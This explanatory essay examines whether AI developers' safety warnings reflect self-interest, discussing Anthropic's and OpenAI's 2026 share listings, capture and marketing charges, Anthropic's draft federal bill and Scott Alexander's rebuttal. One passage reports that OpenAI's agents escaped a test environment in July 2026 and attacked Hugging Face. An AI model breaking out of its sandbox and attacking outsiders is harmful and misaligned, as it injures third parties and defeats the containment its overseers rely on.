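# Assuming self-interest: how views of AI developers' and safety staff's motives affect governance debates

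## What it means to assume self-interest, and whom the assumption concerns

In debates about how to govern artificial intelligence, people often explain what AI companies and their employees say or do by what those companies and employees stand to gain. The self-interest assumption is that people or companies act mainly for their own gain in money, power or status. It bears on whether the public should believe a company's warnings, how strict the law should be, and whether researchers on a company's payroll can judge its products fairly. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

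In 2026 Anthropic warned the public about its own technology and sold its own shares within six months. On 1 June it announced that it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement, which a company must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it offers shares to the public. At about the same time it released its most powerful model yet and published *When AI builds itself*, a paper warning about the pace of AI progress. OpenAI did much the same in the same fortnight, as Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. Moran (2026) recalled the essay in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, when the shares began trading on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering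 (IPO).

Someone who sees that sequence and thinks "of course they would say that" could mean any of three things, each needing a different kind of support.

### Description, precaution, discount

The remark could be a description, meaning that Anthropic's people issue warnings because they profit from them. This is motive attribution, which means explaining what someone says or does by a motive ascribed to them. The familiar charge that the warnings are marketing is one example. Such a claim about causes is true or false, and it may be true of only some executives. It could be tested by looking at what the same people do when a warning costs them money, or whether they gave the warning before they had anything to sell. The word "mainly" in the definition also matters. Hardly anyone denies that money is among the motives at a company worth more than a trillion dollars, so evidence that money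 has some influence falls well short of establishing the assumption.

The remark could also be a precaution. A legislator who has no opinion about Amodei's character may still want rules that would work if he and everyone else in the industry were out for themselves. One argument for this kind of worst-case design comes from public choice theory, the economic study of politics that models officials and voters as pursuing their own interests. Roberto Tallarita, writing in 2024 about Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, took the idea of designing for the worst case from James Madison, who held that a constitution should set ambition against ambition because people are not angels. Tallarita advised AI companies not to ask the public to trust their good intentions but to "prove that we can rely on their interest." On the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "will not bend to either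 business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise does not help much by Tallarita's standard. Amodei may well mean it, but a legislator taking the precaution would want rules that still work if he stops meaning it or someone else has his job.

The remark could also be a discount, a reason to give a particular statement less weight because of who made it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited safety as a reason not to sell shares in 2026. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) called the safety fears "deeply valid" and then pointed out that investors had put more than $180 billion into the company. She reminded readers, without calling Altman a liar, that he had other reasons to talk about the future.

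People often confuse these uses, and the confusion does the most damage when they discount a claim because of the speaker's self-interest. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is seriously dangerous, and that the company would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the model were dangerous and 0.3 if it were safe. The warning is three times as likely if the model is dangerous, so it multiplies the odds by three, from 1:4 to 3:4, and the reader should now put the chance of danger at about 43 percent. Now suppose instead that warnings are so good for business that the company would issue one with probability 0.9 either way. The reader's estimate should then stay at 20 percent, because the warning is equally likely whether or not the model is dangerous.

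Even perfect proof that a company warns for profit would at most make its warning worthless as evidence. It would not make the warning a sign of safety, so the reader's estimate of the danger should stay where other evidence had put it rather than drop to 5 percent or to zero. The warning would lower the estimate only if the company were more likely to warn about a safe model than about a dangerous one, which is a much stranger claim than the one critics usually make.

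A company may gain by sounding alarmed to legislators and calm to investors, so a reader who wants to correct for self-interest first has to decide which interest shaped each document. Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October with about 94 pages of risk factors. These included a catastrophe so costly that the company could not get insurance against it, as described in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a commentator who follows the company, concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. The page count does not show whether the company was candid, since US securities law lets investors sue over material risks that a company leaves out, and lawyers respond by listing everything.

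The precaution is independent of the other two in a different way, because it is justified by the harm that would result from being wrong. A bank that requires two signatures on a large transfer is not accusing either signatory of theft, and a survey showing that 99 percent of bank clerks are honest would be a weak reason to drop the requirement. Similarly, good evidence that AI executives are public-spirited would weaken the description but leave most of the case for outside checks intact. Nor does a legislature's decision to adopt strict rules reveal anyone's motives or give anyone a reason to disbelieve the next safety report. Proof of selfishness also would not show that a given rule works against selfish people. Tallarita thought it might be impossible to make a company's safety commitments enforceable.

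### Whose interest, and interest in what

The claim "Anthropic is self-interested" could refer to the company, its leaders, its staff in general, or its safety staff, whose job is to study or reduce the risks of its AI systems. These parties have different interests, so an argument about one party's motives often doesn't apply to another.

A company's self-interest is mostly pressure from its bills and its owners, rather than a desire like a person's. Anthropic had committed itself to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, which over a full year would come to slightly less than the amount due. The company also held $131.8 billion in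 cash and short-term investments, so it was in no immediate trouble. Still, commitments that large push a company towards growth, whoever runs it and whatever they privately believe.

Anthropic's leaders have a personal financial stake in the company. Each of the seven co-founders held between 241 and 245 million ordinary shares at the end of September, according to the prospectus table reproduced in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, each holding is worth roughly $20 billion. The co-founders also have power that doesn't depend on this wealth, because a separate share, which pays them nothing, gives the seven together a majority on most shareholder votes. Someone who thinks Amodei wants influence and someone who thinks he wants wealth are both assuming self-interest, but they should expect different behaviour from him. A leader who cared only about wealth, for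 example, might give up control for a high enough price.

Wanting to win a race is harder to classify. Mowshowitz read the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A chief executive may want to win that race for the prestige, or because he believes a rival would build the same thing less carefully. The two motives produce nearly the same outward conduct, but only the desire for prestige fits the definition of self-interest. Moran quoted Amodei as saying, before he rang the opening bell, that the aim was to improve the industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time." An ambitious man would also say this, so by the arithmetic above, the statement doesn't help distinguish the two motives.

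Staff at AI developers have salaries, shares, and jobs they would like to keep. Safety staff share these interests but also have an opposing one, because their standing and budgets depend on other people taking the risks seriously. Self-interest can therefore explain a safety researcher's behavior whether she stays quiet (to protect her shares) or raises the alarm (to promote her field). Neither outcome supports an explanation that fits both, unless its defender says in advance which interest should prevail and when.

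People also confuse an employee's interests with the company's. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public message that AI's makers were moving quickly and irresponsibly. Some people on LinkedIn and elsewhere suspected that the resignation was staged ahead of the share sale. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, acknowledged that talk of doom had been good for Anthropic but said the specifics were a problem for the theory. The theory also has a logical gap, because it explains what an employee did by what the company stood to gain. That works only if he shared in the gain, through shares he kept or some arrangement with his former employer, which would need separate evidence.

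### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

Both companies have legal forms meant to keep profit from deciding everything. A nonprofit has no owners who can take its profits, and its directors owe their duties to its stated mission, but it can control a business that has investors. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later added such a business. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, while the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the corporation's board.

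A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists what Delaware law requires the company to balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a specific public benefit, in Anthropic's case the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity." The law does not rank these three, and it allows only stockholders above a minimum holding, not the general public, to sue over how the directors balance them.

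Anthropic has added a structure of its own, which separates votes from money by means of five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, with legal exceptions | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders run | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
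| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

The trust is a precaution built into Anthropic's corporate structure. Anthropic intends its trustees to have no financial stake in the company, so that the people who choose most of the board do not gain when the share price rises. Mowshowitz, however, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Tallarita objects more generally that insulating a board from investors does not ensure that the board itself stays faithful to the mission. This objection also applies to nonprofits, where typically only state attorneys general can enforce the directors' duties, and he thinks they have too much other work and too few staff to do so.

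### Equity and vesting

AI companies commonly pay employees partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to acquire them. An option is a right to buy shares later at a price set when the option is granted, and a restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share on a future date. Vesting is the schedule on which employees come to own the equity the company has granted them. American technology companies commonly use a four-year schedule in which nothing vests until the first anniversary, when a quarter does, and the rest follows in monthly or quarterly instalments.

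An engineer granted 4,000 shares that vest in monthly instalments might resign after eighteen months, keeping 1,500 shares and forfeiting 2,500, which would be worth about $207,500 at Anthropic's offer price. The prospect of losing those shares gives her a reason to stay and to avoid doing anything that might end her employment. The shares she keeps give her a reason to care about the company's value even after she leaves. A former employee may therefore still lose money if her criticism lowers the company's value, or profit if her praise raises it.

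Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges or permits a sale, so they can't readily turn much of this wealth into cash. A listing loosens that restriction gradually. The Tech Portal reported that most of Anthropic's existing shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and that the co-founders and other large holders agreed not to sell for up to 365. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day. The reported terms make no exception for safety staff.

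### Where the share listings stand

Anthropic offered its shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set earlier in November. They opened at $111.50 on the Nasdaq and had fallen to around $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.5 trillion including shares that could still be issued under options and similar rights. By 1 December, its market value was about $1.4 trillion.

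OpenAI remains private. In its 8 June notice, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), the company wrote that it had not decided when to list and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. It now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). Exame also reports that OpenAI is seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after weak demand for a larger round.

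Anthropic's revenue figures are better supported than OpenAI's. Anthropic reported $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, in its amended registration statement, and it is legally responsible for what it files there. OpenAI's filing is still confidential. Its forecasts of $35 billion for 2026 and $105 billion for 2027, which it reportedly gave to investors in private, come from a newspaper account of its fundraising that relied on six unnamed people. OpenAI told the newspaper on the record that its annualised revenue grew by more than 70 percent in the third quarter, but did not give the base figure. Annualised revenue projects revenue from a short period over twelve months, so it is not what the company has earned in a year.

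## Are the companies' warnings commercial? The charge and the reply

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic filed for share listings and, in the same weeks, talked about slowing AI development. Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, called the talk "pre-IPO marketing." Daily Sabah reported his remark along with several other complaints about the companies' motives. Some critics think the warnings advertise the product. Others think they draw attention away from harm that AI already does, or that they help the biggest companies obtain laws that smaller rivals cannot afford to obey. Many people hold more than one of these views, but evidence for one rarely supports another.

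### Warnings as advertising

Software that might wipe out humanity can presumably also do ordinary office work, so critics charge that warning about it is a form of marketing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction doubles as a pitch for the technology's extraordinary power. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), focuses on investors. He argues that insiders who say their work could end the species are also saying that it matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented sums of money.

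*AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an April 2026 column in The Straits Times, describes how OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019 as too dangerous to release. OpenAI later released it anyway, and the only result was more curiosity about the company. The column also describes how Anthropic limited its Mythos model in 2026 to a few approved companies, including Apple and Amazon, because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Finally, the column cites studies going back to the 1940s in which speakers were more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people, when they admitted the weak points of their own case.

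Neither addition strengthens the charge much. If OpenAI's forecast about GPT-2 was wrong, a sincerely worried company could have made the same mistake. The persuasion studies concern speakers who admit a weakness, but a company that calls its model dangerously capable is describing something closer to a strength.

Marcus's position is more mixed than his June remark suggests. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint" for not releasing the model publicly. He also relayed a friend's view that government oversight is needed because outsiders cannot tell real concern from advertising. This argument for precautions holds even if Anthropic's concern is entirely real.

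Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* reports that the investor Michael Burry called the September push to slow AI development "self-serving." He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic gain by making their technology look powerful, and would also gain if a slowdown stopped Chinese and open-source developers from catching up. Burry thought OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing supported this explanation. Critics have now used the marketing explanation both for a company that files to sell shares and for one that postpones the sale, so neither decision counts in a company's favour.

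It would also help to know whether the warnings lead customers or investors to pay more. Anthropic's record share sale does not show that they do, because investors could also see that its revenue had grown about thirteenfold in a year. Fear is not the only way to sell AI, either. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia both have a great deal of AI to sell, and both have played down the need for an industry-wide slowdown.

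### Warnings as a distraction

Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, objects to what the warnings leave out. According to Daily Sabah, she places the real danger "in the present," in job losses, wider surveillance and growing concentrations of power. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says Anthropic has focused on possible future catastrophes since its first safety policy and neglected ordinary failures such as chatbot errors. Criminals have already used Anthropic's Claude for fraud and for attempts to write malicious software. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) likewise thinks that constant attention to doomsday has made the present harms worse.

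These complaints are about an effect, and a company could distract the public without intending to. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, comes closer to a claim about motive. She told the Associated Press, in a September report that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, that the turn towards potential threats puts Silicon Valley in a more comfortable position. Her main example of a neglected danger was military AI, which armed forces already use to kill people. A company might prefer to discuss a future extinction because present harms can already bring opposition and lawsuits, as when neighbours object to a data centre or a fraud victim sues.

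The report also lists uncontrolled hacking among the subjects that the companies would rather avoid. This part of the charge is weak, because Dario Amodei has drawn public attention to such hacking. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human direction, got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, Amodei made incidents of this kind one of his two main reasons for slowing down.

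Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Participants then rated how much various outcomes worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people worried more about the immediate harms than about extinction.

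That is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, in which each person has a fixed capacity for worry and extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because newspapers have limited pages and legislatures have limited days in session. Editors and politicians may therefore have to choose between subjects even if their readers and voters can worry about both. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also little exposure compared with the months of warnings that the American public heard in 2026.

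Proposed laws are probably a better place to look for evidence of distraction. In October 2026 Politico revealed that Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft federal bill that would let the government block an AI model over three dangers: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model's escape from its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) pointed out that the list leaves out AI-powered fraud and other harms. The omission supports Khlaaf's account of where Anthropic's attention goes. It does not show that attention to extreme risks displaced a law on fraud, because Congress has not passed a federal AI law on either.

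### Regulatory capture, from trucking to AI

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its standard form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). To explain why so many rules that supposedly protect the public instead protect the regulated companies, he treated regulation as something that industries buy from politicians.

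Suppose a rule keeps new firms out of a market, and prices rise by $2 a year for each of 100 million customers. If the market has four established firms, they gain $200 million a year, or $50 million each, and will pay lobbyists to keep the rule. A customer who spent a day fighting it would lose more in wages than she could ever recover, and she probably doesn't know the rule exists. Politicians need votes and campaign money, the firms can help with both, and the customers are silent. So the rule survives even though it costs the public at least as much as it gives the firms.

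Stigler also listed what an industry might ask for, including subsidies, help with fixing prices, and limits on substitute products. Above all, he expected that any industry with enough political power would seek control over the entry of new rivals. One of his examples was interstate trucking, where the federal regulator let the number of licensed carriers fall for years although new applicants kept coming.

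In the AI version, warnings create the demand for a rule. Legislators who know little about the technology turn to the companies that issued the warnings, which have the expertise. The resulting rule requires testing, audits and paperwork that cost roughly the same for a large developer as for a small one. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 4 percent of it, while Anthropic, at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, would spend about 0.03 percent. The small developer grows more slowly, or an investor decides not to back it.

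The argument is stronger for open models, which anyone may download and run. Their developers cannot monitor how people use them or withdraw them after release. A law requiring developers to control how their models are used might only inconvenience Anthropic while making open release impossible. In November 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then at Meta, responded to Anthropic's report of a cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human help. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open-source competitors.

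Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, described in the Los Angeles Times report how large companies could get the same protection without any law. If investors and chipmakers come to see them as the safest bet, money and computing power go to them rather than to small competitors. Rolfes called the strategy "genius." A paper from Trinity College Dublin counted 27 ways in which big AI companies shape their own rules. According to *The Black Box Problem* (2026), from the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily, these include hyping the technology's dangers and pushing for self-regulation. The list doesn't settle the argument over Anthropic, which is about what that company did.

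### Sacks, Clark and the bill

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation. On 14 October 2025, he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

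Before this quarrel, in May 2025, Anthropic had lobbied members of Congress to vote against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The bill was very important to the administration, and Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that White House staff had come to see the company as an obstacle. Then in September California passed Senate Bill 53, which requires AI developers to disclose safety information and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly.

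Clark called the attack "perplexing." According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he replied that Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard and backed the California bill only because Congress had not produced one. He said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and warned that without such rules AI might end up regulated as restrictively as nuclear power.

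Sacks had raised this theme earlier, and his view was less dismissive than the word "fear-mongering" suggests. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article celebrating him, quotes a May 2025 podcast in which he called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about." He complained that Anthropic exaggerated them beyond any evidence, and he inferred a hidden agenda from the exaggeration. That inference holds only if Anthropic did exaggerate. If the evidence for the danger has since improved, and the attack on Hugging Face is at least relevant to that, then the case for an agenda has weakened without anyone learning anything new about Amodei's motives.

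Clark's point about thresholds is the most useful part of his reply because anyone can check it. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would be exempt. The rules would bind rivals like OpenAI and Google, which can afford compliance about as easily as Anthropic can. This is strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants to burden small companies with paperwork. It does not rule out a weaker claim about companies just above the threshold, for which the 4 percent in the earlier example might be a real burden, or about large developers that give their models away.

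By August 2026 Sacks was attacking a different proposal, for a body to oversee AI modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI," after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and said that models would wait in line for testing while China won the race. He predicted "pure regulatory capture." But a queue for the most advanced models would delay the companies that make them, including Anthropic. Sacks would have to show that it would delay other companies more, which could still benefit Anthropic.

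Anthropic's draft bill is better evidence for a different accusation. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and that no other federal agency could do so. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override certain state laws, including some in California. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

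Zvi Mowshowitz, who believes the dangers are real, was angrier about this than Sacks had been about the California bill. He wrote in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic's policy team seemed to have chosen "protecting their business interests" over safety. He found that Anthropic's draft overrode more state law and had weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives. An earlier complaint, summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* on the Effective Altruism Forum, was that Anthropic had worked to weaken safety bills in California and New York while keeping its reputation for supporting oversight.

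Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only if it passed a very strong federal standard. He agreed that the draft could be better and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states keep an important role. Mowshowitz answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was nowhere near a very strong standard. Cimino's account removes the apparent contradiction with Anthropic's lobbying in 2025. The remaining disagreement is about how strong a federal law must be to justify giving up state laws, and the draft required less than many safety advocates would accept.

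Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was more charitable. He thought the draft "pretty reasonable" though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and noted that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency shutdown powers if they expected a hostile president to abuse them. Anthropic had reason to fear this. In February 2026 the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon, and in June the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A company would have wanted the clause about the federal judge whether it was protecting its revenue or protecting itself from political revenge.

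Sacks and Mowshowitz both call Anthropic's conduct self-interested, but Sacks expected the company to ask for heavy rules, while Mowshowitz complains that it asked for light ones. The draft fits Mowshowitz's account better, since a company that wanted the state to keep rivals out would have little reason to limit the state's power so strictly. The draft is also evidence against the view that sincere fear of AI is all that shapes Anthropic's policy proposals.

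### Safety staff as cover

Some opponents of AI development make a related charge against the companies' safety staff, calling their work safety-washing, which means presenting work as safety work mainly to improve a company's reputation. They argue that a respected safety team makes a company look responsible, so worried engineers feel able to join, legislators feel able to wait, and the company goes on building what its own staff say might kill everyone. On this view, a talented safety researcher does more harm than a mediocre one because she makes the company look more responsible.

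Khlaaf has said something similar about Anthropic as a whole, describing a "veneer of safety" that it used to market itself and was now dropping. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over its approach to safety and now runs an advocacy group, made a political version of the argument in September 2026. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's will to act. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation was not enough and called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier development. If Krueger is right that a moratorium is needed, embedded evaluators and better testing are ways of avoiding one.

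Most of this argument is about effects, although the word "washing" suggests a motive. A safety researcher may care only about safety and still make her employer look good, so her salary, shares and sincerity are irrelevant. Judging the charge would require comparing how much her work protects the company's public image with the accidents it prevents, and nobody has a good way to measure either. The charge would be easier to sustain against a team whose findings never delayed a release or embarrassed the company. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, answered the Associated Press along these lines when she noted that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

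### Alexander's reply

In October 2026 Scott Alexander answered the marketing, distraction and capture charges together on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Many debates about AI are hard to resolve, he wrote, but in this one the cynical stories "are clearly false." He argued that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be stupid.

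For the first argument he cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Alexander says most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. He also cites two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. The third, LeCun, is not worried. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology, and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10 to 50 percent. Yoshua Bengio turned to activism in the same year.

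The survey gives weaker support than Alexander suggests for his claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because the figures he gives combine the two groups. "At least 10 percent" also puts a researcher who says 10 percent in the same group as Kokotajlo, who says about 80. In AI Impacts' previous survey, run in 2023 with 2,778 respondents, the share who gave 10 percent or more ranged from about 38 to 51 percent depending on how the question described the outcome, and the median answer was 5 or 10 percent. A typical AI researcher therefore seems to think that catastrophe is unlikely but far from negligible, and is much less worried than the campaigners.

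Hinton is an awkward example of an outsider, since he had worked at Google for a decade. People who leave a company to campaign are also self-selected, so the alarm of dozens of former employees, including Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon, doesn't show what the average former employee thinks. The experts' opinions aren't fully independent of the companies' either, because many people who worried about AI early on knew one another, and some later founded Anthropic.

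Still, the argument's main point holds. An academic with no shares gains nothing when Anthropic's valuation rises, so if a large proportion of such academics see a serious risk, the wish to sell shares cannot be the main reason people see one. A reader who distrusts Amodei can ignore him and consider the academics' views instead.

The second argument is that Amodei was discussing AI risk before he had a commercial interest in it. In October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry, he took part in a long written debate about the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped to make AI organisations cooperate. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how that would help the company raise money and win.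 Huxiu's *十年仇怨与一生的死敌* (2026), a Chinese history of the feud between the two companies, reports that in 2016 Brockman wanted to promote the prospects of AI to the public, while Amodei argued for caution and for telling the government first. If Amodei had been planning to use fear as advertising, he would have had little reason to prefer a private briefing.

Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. Alexander says Musk had no AI ventures at the time. Musk ran no AI company then, but he had already invested in two, DeepMind and Vicarious. Altman's warning is also weaker evidence than Amodei's that concern about AI came before commercial interest in it. Emails that came out in Musk's lawsuit against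 OpenAI show that Altman proposed an AI project to Musk in May 2015, three months after the warning.

These dates are close to decisive evidence against the idea that the leaders invented the danger to sell a product. They are much weaker evidence about how the leaders use their belief in that danger now. Amodei could have sincerely feared AI in 2013 and still, in 2026, decide with Anthropic's position in mind when to publish an essay, which risks to emphasise and which clauses to put in a bill. The draft bill is the obvious example, and nothing he said in 2013 bears on whether a federal judge should have to approve a suspension.

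Altman wrote in his old post that in an ideal world, "regulation would slow down the bad guys and speed up the ..." Someone can sincerely believe that, found a company, conclude that his company is the good guys, and then lobby for the rules that Stigler's theory predicts. The economist Bruce Yandle described a related pattern in the 1980s. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, bootleggers wanted the same ban because it was good for their trade, and the law passed with the support of both. In an AI company, the same person may have both the moral and the commercial motive.

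Alexander's third argument is that these corporate plots, if real, "would be incredibly dumb." Surprisingly, the best support for it comes from LeCun. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports an interview in which he said that telling people AI could kill them all was the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Fortune (2026) made the same point using airlines, which learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising and confine it to the briefing before take-off, because mentioning it makes passengers think about crashes. Amodei's warnings have also earned him the hostility of a president who calls such fears a "hoax," which is costly for a company with government customers.

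But a warning that frightens the public may still impress a bank that wants the most capable software available, or an engineer choosing between job offers. Amodei denies that the warnings have hurt the industry's image. He blames the industry for not yet delivering enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. If he is right, the warnings harm him less than the argument from stupidity requires. Companies also run foolish campaigns fairly often, so a plan's foolishness is only modest evidence that nobody adopted it.

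The argument works best against the most conspiratorial version of the charge, in which rival executives who dislike each other agree to frighten the world for profit. Regulatory capture doesn't require such an agreement, only that each company lobby for the version of a rule that suits it.

### What the critics stand to gain

LeCun's comments raise a difficulty for the critics. In November 2025 he accused companies like Anthropic of stoking fear to shut out competitors. By October 2026 he was calling Amodei "completely deluded," which implies that Amodei believes his own warnings, something LeCun had earlier seemed to deny. The two accusations are compatible if LeCun thinks that sincere fear produces rules which happen to favour big companies, and he does say that regulatory capture worries him more than extinction. But that is an objection to the effects of the warnings, and it doesn't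 depend on Amodei's motives.

LeCun also has a company, AMI Labs, which is betting on a different kind of AI from the language models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Other critics have something at stake too. Sacks invests in start-ups and was defending the administration's policy. Nvidia's Huang, whose company would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, has said Amodei believes that AI is "so scary that only they should do it." A leaked memo attributed to Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, described Anthropic's story as "built on fear, restriction," and the rule of a small elite, according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’*. Dresser competes with Anthropic for customers. Altman, by Huxiu's account, accuses the Amodeis of using panic about extinction to build regulatory barriers, although he has issued some of the most famous extinction warnings himself.

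Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he profits from them should discount Huang's reassurances for the same reason, though not necessarily by as much. Huang would probably reassure people whether or not AI were dangerous, so his reassurances are nearly worthless as evidence, whereas Amodei gave his warning even when he had nothing to sell. Whittaker, Shoker and Khlaaf have less obvious financial stakes than the executives, and their complaint about neglected harms would deserve an answer even if their stakes were large.

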